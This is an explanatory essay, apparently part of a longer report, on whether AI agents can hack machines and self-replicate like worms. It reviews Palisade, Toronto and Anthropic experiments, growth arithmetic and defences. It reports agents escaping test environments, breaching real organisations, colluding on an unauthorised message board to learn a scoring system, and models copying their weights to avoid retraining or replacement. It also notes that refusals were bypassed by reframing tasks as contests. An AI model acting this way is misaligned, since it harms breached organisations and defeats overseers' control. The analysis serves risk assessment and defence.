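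Others think the comparison fails because N or s would be different for AI. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), an expert named Watkins says that copying a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network" because it needs so much computing power. If so, N is much smaller for AI, since few hosts could run the copy. On the research blog CleverHans, the Toronto group that built an AI-driven worm calls it a "qualitative shift" because it works out an attack for each target instead of carrying fixed ones. That would raise s, since the worm could enter hosts that have no flaw in common.

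A program with very little capability can do enormous harm if it needs few resources to copy itself and a great many hosts have a weakness it can use. Capability still limits what the program can do on each host. Slammer could not have worn out centrifuges while the plant's engineers blamed their own equipment, as Stuxnet did. But it disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre without doing anything that difficult.

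## Can AI agents copy themselves onto other machines?

In May 2026 researchers published an experiment in which an AI agent on a rented computer in Canada broke into one in the United States and installed a working copy of itself. That copy broke into a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy broke into one in India. The researchers had told the agent to do this and had prepared every machine, so the experiment is not evidence that an agent would spread without being asked.

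*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) calls these capability and propensity. The paper, from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, also divides capability into breaking into a machine and copying the agent onto it. Earlier experiments tested only the copying, because researchers gave the agent access to the second machine.

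### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, connected 32 models to the same harness and told each agent to replicate itself. They chose mainly open-weight models, whose copies would not depend on a company's servers. The target was a container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate one, and the researchers gave the agent the credentials for it. The agent had to copy its weights and harness into the container and get both running. To make this harder, the researchers left some necessary software off the installation list. A trial succeeded only if the copy answered a greeting.

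Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and a Qwen model with 33 billion, each succeeded seven times. A smaller Qwen model that can run on a mid-range personal computer succeeded three times. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would have about a 1 in 18 chance of failing all ten trials, so a few of the other 21 agents may have been capable too.

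Agents with better general scores tended to copy themselves more reliably (a correlation of 0.69). This suggests that copying is ordinary computer administration, which improves with a model's other abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the task and judged the risk low. Pan and colleagues argued that those tests had failed to bring out what the models could do, but they could not check this directly because the companies had not published enough detail about their harnesses.

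The same group had made similar claims about two models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). A critique of that study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, called the task rather trivial, because it mostly involved about 30 steps of the command-line work that language models do well. The criticism is fair and largely applies to the 2025 study too, but it is not very reassuring, since the worms also spread by repeating something simple.

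To replicate outside a laboratory, an agent would need to do more than copy files. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A model can score that high without being reliable, because a task counts as solved if any one of ten attempts works. An agent with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt would solve just over half of its tasks.

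The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the success rate on such component tasks rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This rate doesn't measure the chance of completing the whole sequence. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of getting through each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

### Breaking in first

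Palisade tested the whole sequence. In each run, the agent started on one computer and targeted another, which ran a small web application where the researchers had planted a single flaw. They used four such applications, each with a different type of flaw that was common and easy to exploit. They prompted the agent to break into the target and install a model and harness on it, but did not tell it what the flaw was.

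The researchers measured progress by eight milestones. Four covered the break-in, from finding the application to gaining administrator access. The other four covered the copying, from finding the model's files to getting an answer from the copy.

Strictly speaking, only the Qwen agents replicated themselves, by copying their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

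| Model running the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
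| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability. Qwen models often refused on the ground that the task was unauthorised access, but the researchers could get round this by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing. The last column better shows how often these particular prompts produced a copy.

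The milestones help explain the jump from 6 per cent for Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. All three Claude models gained an administrator's powers in nearly every run they did not refuse, so almost all of the improvement was in copying. Opus 4 broke in 36 times out of 36 but moved the weights only eight times, and only two of those copies worked. An outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, told Live Science that the trajectory was the "genuinely new" part of the study. That seems right, but Claude improved mostly at installing software. The flaws were too easy to exploit for the study to show whether the models had become better at hacking.

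Air and colleagues also point out that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had to install a model several times larger. The samples were also so small that either agent's true rate could be anywhere between a fifth and almost a half.

### Copies that make copies

To test whether the copies could spread further, the researchers saved the target machine as an agent had left it, then had the copy on it attack a new machine with a different flaw. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B produced another working copy in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals. At 6 per cent, a copy needs about 16 attempts on average to produce one more, so its reproduction number would exceed one only if it could try more than 16 suitable machines before somebody shut it down.

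The run across four countries was a tougher test because nobody intervened between steps. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. Each copy started the next and passed it the prompt, and the agent made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers ended the run. This was a single demonstration, so we can't estimate from it how often such a chain would succeed.

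The experiment also left out many obstacles that would stop an agent elsewhere. The prompt named the target, so the agent didn't have to find one online. Every target had hardware that could run the model, which few computers have. None had a firewall for its web application or software to detect intruders, and each application held login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

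Palisade also built a public simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the experiment, so it leaves out the part of the worm growth equation that slows an outbreak as vulnerable hosts run out. The researchers describe the result as an upper limit.

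In October 2026 Anthropic published a longer chain, but its agent did not copy the model running it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the agent used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. It spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and to seven in the other. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The devices also accepted connections without a password. Michael Bailey, who studied the Mirai botnet, told Engadget that the exploit was trivial and that calling this self-replication was "somewhat of a misnomer."

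Anthropic's researchers also let each copy pass on notes about the problems it had solved. With these notes, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to more than 80 per cent, according to ynet's *כמו וירוס*. Copies of the Morris worm did not even share their lists of infected machines. Palisade's success rates fell from step to step, but if agents can pass on what they learn, later copies might succeed more often than earlier ones.

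According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry about this around the summer of 2027. Both dates are for replication in principle, and an agent could replicate in a laboratory test long before it could spread among defended machines.

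### Would an agent try?

The Morris worm copied itself because Morris wrote it to do so. Someone can also tell an AI agent to replicate, as Palisade did, so a replicating agent can be dangerous even if it has no tendency to spread on its own. That tendency matters when nobody has told the agent to spread.

AI models have tried to copy themselves in several experiments. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues found in the same year that models told they would be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server. In both cases the researchers had built a situation in which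 copying served a purpose, so the results show that the right circumstances can trigger an attempt but give little indication of how often those circumstances would arise in ordinary use.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tried to make the situation more realistic. They put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster, a group of computers that share work, without mentioning replication. In one task, the service became overloaded and the agent had to restore it. In the other, an automatic process was shutting down instances of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Each agent could start more instances of itself, and the researchers recorded how often it started more than the task required. These are some of the results, from ten trials of each task.

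| Model | Too many copies under heavy load | Too many copies under threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The evidence for this is weak. In the second task, agents were told to keep the service running while something else shut it down, and starting extra instances is an obvious way to comply. An agent that starts too many may just be cautious. To separate caution from self-preservation, the researchers would need to repeat the task with a service unrelated to the agent. A general drive to survive, activated by the threat of shutdown, would also not easily explain why o4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B made excess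 copies less often under threat.

Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as moving weights, code and everything needed to run them onto other machines without supervision. The copying in the experiment fell short of this definition. An agent started extra instances inside a cluster it was already managing, and the weights of the Claude and GPT models never left their developers' servers.

In a further test, the researchers added a rule against using the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini copied itself fell from 90 to 20 per cent, then rose to 30 per cent when they also threatened to shut it down for failing. They took this as a sign that self-preservation could override a rule, but the rise was one trial in ten. The Claude models in this test made no more copies than required, with or without the threat.

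An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), used a similar design and described an agent's unprompted decision to replicate as "autonomous intent". That description assumes what the experiment needs to establish, because an agent can decide to start another copy just to handle a heavy load, as an administrator adds a server on a busy day.

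The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests, even as the models' scores rose. Air and colleagues think this could change, because developers are training models to pursue longer goals, and an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish a long task. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but so far there is more evidence that agents can replicate than that they would do so unprompted.

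### Replication in developers' safety policies

Some developers have relaxed their rules on replication while models' measured ability to replicate has risen. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, the ability to replicate autonomously was originally a reason to apply stricter protections called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that did not require those protections. The 2026 version of the policy removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

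OpenAI made a similar change. Its Preparedness Framework had listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among the most serious risks from a model's autonomy, according to Pan and colleagues. In 2025, the second version of the framework moved replication from the capabilities OpenAI tracks to a research category. Air and colleagues note that a model's ability to replicate therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release it.

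One argument for these changes is that closed models cannot normally reach their own weights, and someone who wants a replicating agent can download an open-weight model that neither policy covers. Anthropic's October experiment also shows that a company can keep studying replication after dropping the threshold. But research alone does not commit a company in advance to act on what it finds, as a threshold does. In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in which agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

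### Has any agent spread outside a test?

AI agents have broken into real organisations, but none is known to have installed a working copy of itself on an outside computer. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a language model running locally.

Some agents had already left their test environments. Live Science reported that in December 2025 scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental agent that got out and mined cryptocurrency without permission. According to Futurism, Anthropic said a preview version of its Mythos model escaped a closed environment, gained internet access and sent a message to a researcher's phone. Air and colleagues note that the Mythos incident involved no transfer of weights and no replication.

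A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The attack grew because agents that were already running joined it, not because one agent installed hundreds of copies of itself.

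At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. This is closer to what a worm does, but the systems ran the package, not a copy of Mythos 5, and there is no sign that the package published further copies, as Shai-Hulud did.

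Reports from October describe attempted break-ins but no case of replication. Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare* cites findings by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, that agents apparently tried to break into government websites in the United States and Canada. The evidence pointed to agents developed by Google and OpenAI. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* says that Anthropic's October results came from a controlled network and did not mean that an AI system had already spread across the internet.

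Experts disagreed about how much weight to give that study. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found it technically interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the summer's incidents made it reasonable to consider autonomous spread, though nobody yet knew how likely it was. Her view fits the evidence better. Palisade's agents copied themselves but attacked only machines that the researchers had made vulnerable. The agents in the July incidents got into real organisations but did not copy themselves. No known agent has done both, but the two abilities now exist in models released within months of each other.

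An agent might also move only its harness. *Personality self-replicators* considers this threat and describes Moltbunker, a project that claims to let agents replicate across a network with no central operator. The author suspects Moltbunker is a cryptocurrency scam, but thinks a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, but a few copies on neglected servers could go unnoticed for much longer.

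## Is a worm that devises its own attacks different in kind?

A fixed-exploit worm can enter only hosts that have the flaws its author chose, so people can stop it by patching those flaws. An adaptive worm uses a model to work out a way into each host it meets. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto called this "a fundamentally new class of threat" and argued that patching particular flaws would not stop it. If an administrator patches one flaw, the worm can look for another on the same machine.

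They give patching too much credit when they write that fixing a finite set of software flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. That was true of Slammer and WannaCry, but NotPetya used stolen passwords to enter patched computers, Mirai needed only default passwords, and ILOVEYOU exploited no software flaw. So although an adaptive worm is easy to distinguish from WannaCry, it is harder to show that it differs in kind from NotPetya.

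### The Toronto experiment

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The machines ran several versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited. Others were mistakes in setting up or using a machine, such as leaving a default password in place. An attacker usually has no ready-made exploit for a set-up mistake, because it can take a different form in every company, while a published flaw is much the same wherever it occurs.

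The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor, and the researchers did not retrain the model. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy on one machine, gave it no information about the network's layout or weaknesses, and let it run for seven days without intervening. Because copies could alter their own program, the researchers did not rely on the worm's records of its progress but inspected each host independently to confirm that a copy was running there.

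On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access on 23.1 hosts, and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half of the network. The longest chains of copies were seven generations long.

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts, which is 70 per cent, not the 73.8 per cent that Guan and colleagues report and TechTarget repeated. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of vulnerabilities identified, gives 73.8 per cent, so the researchers seem to have used that number instead of the number of hosts. The error is too small to affect their argument, and their figure for infections, 61.8 per cent, is correct.

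Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a host succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out. The worm still got into most of the network because its copies kept trying. About 30 per cent of hosts were never breached during the week. Some were probably much harder than others, because five attempts would breach 94 per cent of hosts if every attempt had the same independent 44 per cent chance. The difficult hosts accumulated many failed attempts, which lowered the overall success rate. With every host weighted equally, the rate was 52 per cent for published flaws and 55 per cent for set-up mistakes.

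### What the programmers supplied

The model had a great deal of help from its harness, which divided each attack into stages, provided advice for the current stage, and kept notes so that the model would not repeat failed approaches. The harness also let copies share what they had learned about the network. Guan and colleagues suggest that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, which a harness can provide. If so, a developer who tested this model with a simple harness would have judged it much less dangerous than it was.

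The worm relied most on the researchers' own programming when it copied itself. On its own, the model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation. The model stepped in when these tools failed on an unfamiliar system. With this help, the worm installed a copy on 88 per cent of the hosts it had exploited. That rate can't be compared with Palisade's results, because Palisade's agents had to do the installation themselves. The Toronto worm devised its own attacks, but people had written most of its copying routine beforehand, as Morris had for his.

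A separate test used three additional hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 per cent. Success ranged from 13 of 27 attempts on one host to 15 of 17 on another.

The worm described in *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) was tested on machines with no direct internet access, and it drew on public documents that the researchers had supplied. Goldman's report that the worm could read new security advisories online in real time went further than the test showed. For two of the three flaws, a single document with published instructions was enough. Being able to use such documents is still an advantage over a conventional worm, whose author would have to write new exploit code and release a new version. But the test did not show that the worm could find the right document among thousands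 of irrelevant or mistaken ones.

### A longer list of exploits

The Morris worm had four ways in, so Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit that studies machine-learning security, drew too sharp a contrast when he told Goldman that earlier worms each relied on one particular bug, whereas this one can use "any bug that it can find." Guan and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier worms carried several exploits, and that security-testing software can already try a large library of them automatically.

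It might not matter much to a defender whether a worm devises its own attacks or carries a very long list of them. Suppose each kind of weakness is present on 5 per cent of hosts, independently of the others. The table shows how many hosts a worm could enter if it could exploit 1, 4, 20 or 100 kinds.

| Kinds of weakness the worm can exploit | Hosts it can enter | After people fix one kind everywhere | After people fix half the cases of every kind |
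|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 62% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 92% |

Fixing one kind of weakness stops the worm in the first row but barely affects the worm in the third. The change from row to row is gradual, however, and the table would be the same for a worm that carried all 20 exploits from the start. By this measure, an adaptive worm differs from the Morris worm only in degree. On a real network, weaknesses tend to occur together on neglected machines, so a worm with many exploits would probably reach fewer hosts than the table suggests.

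Defenders can, however, discover a fixed list of exploits. Once researchers had taken the Morris worm apart, they knew every way it could get into a machine. Taking the Toronto worm apart would reveal its tools and its library of documents, but not which set-up mistake it would exploit at the next company. The worm's 55 per cent success rate against such mistakes is the best evidence that it did something a longer list of exploits could not easily do. It also exploited published flaws about as often without standard security-testing software as with it.

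The main experiment did not include a conventional worm with a long list of exploits on the same network for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 20.4 infections required any improvisation.

### Who does the adapting

People had to adapt earlier worms and botnets to different targets. Michael Bailey, who studied Mirai, told Engadget that it already ran on devices such as routers and cameras, which had different kinds of processor. Somebody had to prepare a version for each kind. Bailey expects AI to take over this work, which would alter "the economics between attackers and defenders" without producing new kinds of attack. He was commenting on Anthropic's October experiment, not the one in Toronto, and he did not think Anthropic had convincingly demonstrated such automation.

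Bruce Schneier took a similar view in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. He said criminals already take over household appliances, so the risk is not new, but AI can do it with unprecedented speed and scale. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, argued in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) that the Toronto worm's intelligence lay in how quickly it could choose and order attacks on known weaknesses.

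Others think the ability to learn makes the new worms different. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, says that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions. Ariel Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, draws the same distinction in Free Press Journal's *What Are Self-Replicating AI Worms?* But the Toronto worm's model did not change during the experiment. The worm learned only in the sense that it recorded what it had tried and shared its findings with other copies.

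Even if AI only makes existing work cheaper, it could greatly increase the number of people who suffer attacks. Suppose a small firm has set up its server in an unusual and careless way. Working out how to break in would take a skilled person a day and cost $400, but a criminal could expect to make only $100 from the server, so the attack wouldn't be worthwhile. If an agent can do the same work on hijacked computers for almost nothing, the attack becomes profitable, and so do attacks on many thousands of other small firms, each with its own mistakes.

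Guan and colleagues make this economic argument in general terms. Skilled attackers used to reserve tailored attacks for valuable targets, while worms spread with little effort but could exploit only the flaws they were built to exploit. An adaptive worm spreads with as little effort and tailors its attack to each host. A firm could no longer count on being too small or unusual to attack, even though each break-in may be ordinary.

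### Planted flaws and absent defenders

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the study was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment." Every host had a weakness and could connect to every other host, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues call these conditions artificial and say that the experiment tested whether the worm could reason about weaknesses, not whether it could find rare ones or avoid detection.

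The share of hosts that are vulnerable matters a lot for a worm that spends so long on each one. Slammer lost about a quarter of a millisecond on an address with no host to infect, whereas the Toronto worm made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. It failed to identify the planted weakness in 18 per cent of attempts, most often because it reported a flaw that did not exist or concentrated on a harmless program. If nine hosts in ten had no weakness to find, the worm might waste most of its time on such false leads. That would slow it down, but the experiment can't show by how much.

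Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who had also questioned Palisade's test conditions, told Goldman that monitoring and login barriers in real companies could dramatically change the outcome, but he still considered the research an important warning. There is some evidence that AI agents can cope with real networks. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which a system of agents called ARTEMIS outperformed nine out of ten professional security testers on an organisation's live network. However, ARTEMIS used large commercial models and did not copy itself.

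Criminals have since begun to use agents that adapt to their targets. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported in November that attackers were letting agents carry out whole stages of break-ins. Google found evidence that at least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. The FBI warned that attackers had been using a tool called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other fields. Google said the break-in methods had not changed, which supports the view that AI has mainly made attackers faster.

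These tools make the doubts about the Toronto experiment less persuasive than they were in June when it comes to breaking into machines. But none of the tools is known to install copies of itself on its victims' machines, so the doubts still apply to spreading.

### Which defences still work

Some of the quickest fixes for past worms, such as WannaCry's kill switch, depended on a detail of the worm's code. The Toronto worm rewrote parts of its own program several times after an attempt failed, without being told to. Defenders therefore can't count on such a fix continuing to work against an adaptive worm.

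Measures that restrict any intruder are more likely to work against an adaptive worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that patching, dividing networks, cancelling stolen passwords and isolating infected hosts would still block the Toronto worm's routes. It cites Guan and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation, and the experiment did not test these measures. But the reasoning is sound, because an adaptive worm still has to reach a machine with a weakness it can exploit.

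Patching a single flaw would not stop the worm, because it would find another hole. Tom Vazdar, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, gave this reason when he told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of it." But patching many flaws at once would leave the worm fewer hosts to enter, as the last column of the table shows, and it would take longer to get into each remaining host.

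Defenders also have to patch faster. WannaCry's victims had two months to install the patch, but Guan and colleagues say their worm can exploit a new flaw within hours of its publication. Attackers who don't use worms create similar pressure. When maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, released fixes for two serious flaws on 21 October 2026, the network company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. In TechTarget, Mike Wilkes, head of information security at the vendor Aikido Security, advised companies to put temporary protection in place within hours and install the patch within days.

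Some devices will never get a patch. Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. That exaggerates, since many manufacturers issue router updates, but it fairly describes a cheap TV box whose maker no longer supports it.

Guan and colleagues expect that even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit their worm. If they had divided their 33 hosts into three completely separate groups of 11, the worm could have infected no more than 11, compared with the average of 20.4 it actually infected. Real companies need some connections between departments, and an adaptive worm could look for them, so barriers would usually slow it without completely confining it.

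Copies of the Toronto worm passed on any passwords they found. A password that works on many machines is therefore even more dangerous than it was with NotPetya, because a copy anywhere on the network can use it. Separate passwords for each machine and two-factor authentication reduce this danger without anyone having to predict which flaw the worm will exploit. After an outbreak, administrators also have to replace the stolen passwords, as Shai-Hulud's victims did, or surviving copies could use the old ones to return to cleaned machines.

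A filter that looks for a specific piece of code or text is of little use against a program that writes new code for each target. Defenders can instead look for unusual behaviour, such as one machine probing many others or repeatedly failing to break in. Agee thought that even basic monitoring could flag some of the Toronto worm's activity. Wilkes suggested watching for unexpected use of graphics processors, which the worm needs to run its model.

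The Toronto worm was noisy partly because its makers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might be harder to spot. Google found that real attackers' tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, but it expects them to become stealthier.

Detection helps only if people act on it in time. The worm in Toronto spread at a roughly steady rate at first and reached half the network in about five days, or 3.3 new hosts a day. If it kept to that pace from the start, the first copy infected a new host about every seven hours. Defenders would have had to disconnect each infected machine within about seven hours, on average, to keep the reproduction number below one. If only a quarter of the hosts had been vulnerable, they might have had a little over a day. That is much longer than the 12 seconds defenders had against Slammer,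 but organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, so many would still be too late.

Defenders can use the same AI models to find weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker does. Lie described the defensive and offensive uses as mirrors of each other. There were signs of this in October 2026, when Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude had apparently helped find many of them. An OpenAI initiative also led the team that developed the PHP fixes.

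Defenders have the advantage of open, full access to their own machines. But they have to repair the flaws they find, and Herbert-Voss told Goldman that most organisations already have more vulnerabilities than they can realistically fix. Finding more could lengthen the queue unless AI also helps people decide which flaws to fix first and check that patches are safe to install. The Toronto worm could fail in more than half of its attempts and still spread, but a hospital cannot install patches that break its scanners nearly that often.

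## Do model size and computing needs keep AI replication slow?

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. In the larger runs of Air and colleagues' Palisade experiment, agents moved about 119 gigabytes (GB) of weights, more than 300 million times as much. The copy then needs a computer that can run the model, and few computers can. An outbreak of such agents would therefore be slower than Slammer and have fewer computers to spread to. It could still grow if each copy made more than one further copy before somebody removed it.

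### Moving the weights

At eight bits per byte, 119 GB is 952 billion bits. Moving that much data takes about two hours and 39 minutes over a connection that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, and 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

| What has to move | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
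| Slammer, in one packet | 404 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| A model with 9 billion parameters | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| A model with 27 billion parameters | 27 GB | 36 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Palisade's largest model, Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | More than 1,000 GB | More than 22 hours | More than 2 hours |

The sizes of the two smallest models are estimates that assume half a byte and one byte per parameter. Developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which usually lowers its quality somewhat.

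These times assume that the sending computer can upload at the connection's full speed. Home connections often upload much more slowly than they download, and at 20 megabits a second an infected home computer would need over 13 hours to send 119 GB. An agent can avoid this delay by having the new host download the weights from a public website. Some of Palisade's agents did so without prompting, after working out that the model was available on Hugging Face. The website could block such downloads if it recognised them, but they may be hard to pick out because people download popular open-weight models all the time.

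Large files also cause failures. In one set of 114 Palisade runs, the agent found the model's files in 49 runs but copied the weights in only 22. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at this stage to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

A complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes. An agent outside a laboratory would probably take longer, because in most runs the attacking and target machines were containers on the same server, so the weights hardly had to travel.

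### From one host to two million

Growing from one infected host to about two million, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet, takes 21 doublings. At Slammer's early pace, that would take three minutes. It would take 21 hours if the number of infected hosts doubled every hour, and three weeks if it doubled every day.

Palisade's agents needed close to an hour to make one copy. At that rate, an agent could reach two million copies in 21 hours only if it kept finding new hosts, including about a million for the final doubling. If only 10,000 machines on the internet had a suitable graphics processor and a flaw that the agent could exploit, growth would end between the 13th and 14th doublings. A faster connection would only make growth end a few hours sooner.

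Nobody has published a count of such machines. Air and colleagues say only a small fraction of internet-reachable servers have the right hardware, and they think finding exploitable ones is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory. Their agents did not have to search because the prompt named the target.

Searching for a suitable machine could easily take longer than copying the model to it. An intruder usually can't tell from outside whether a server has a graphics processor. Suppose one in a hundred exploitable servers has a graphics processor and each break-in takes ten minutes. The agent would then spend about 17 hours breaking into servers for every machine that could run a copy, even if every break-in succeeded.

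Smaller models take less time to move and can run on more computers. The research group Epoch AI treats 40 billion parameters as the limit for a high-end consumer graphics card, and Palisade's two most capable small models have 27 and 35 billion. An agent built on either one could run on some gaming computers as well as on servers.

An outbreak would not need millions of hosts to be hard to stop. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI might soon copy itself to "thousands of computers around the world" and that nobody could then shut it down. Thousands of hosts with suitable hardware is more plausible than millions. But the Conficker Working Group stopped the controllers of a much larger botnet from using it, so the number of hosts doesn't alone determine whether people can contain an outbreak.

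### The reproduction number of an agent

For a replicating agent, the reproduction number R is the product of three quantities:

R = attempts per day × success rate × days before removal

The time for each attempt includes finding a target. If a copy makes two attempts a day, succeeds in 6 per cent of them and survives for ten days, it makes an average of R = 2 × 0.06 × 10 = 1.2 further copies, so the outbreak grows slowly. While most suitable hosts are still uninfected, the doubling time is 0.69 × (days before removal)/(R − 1), or about five weeks in this example.

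| Attempts per day | Success rate | Days before removal | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 33% | 10 | 79 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 10 | 1.2 | 5 weeks |
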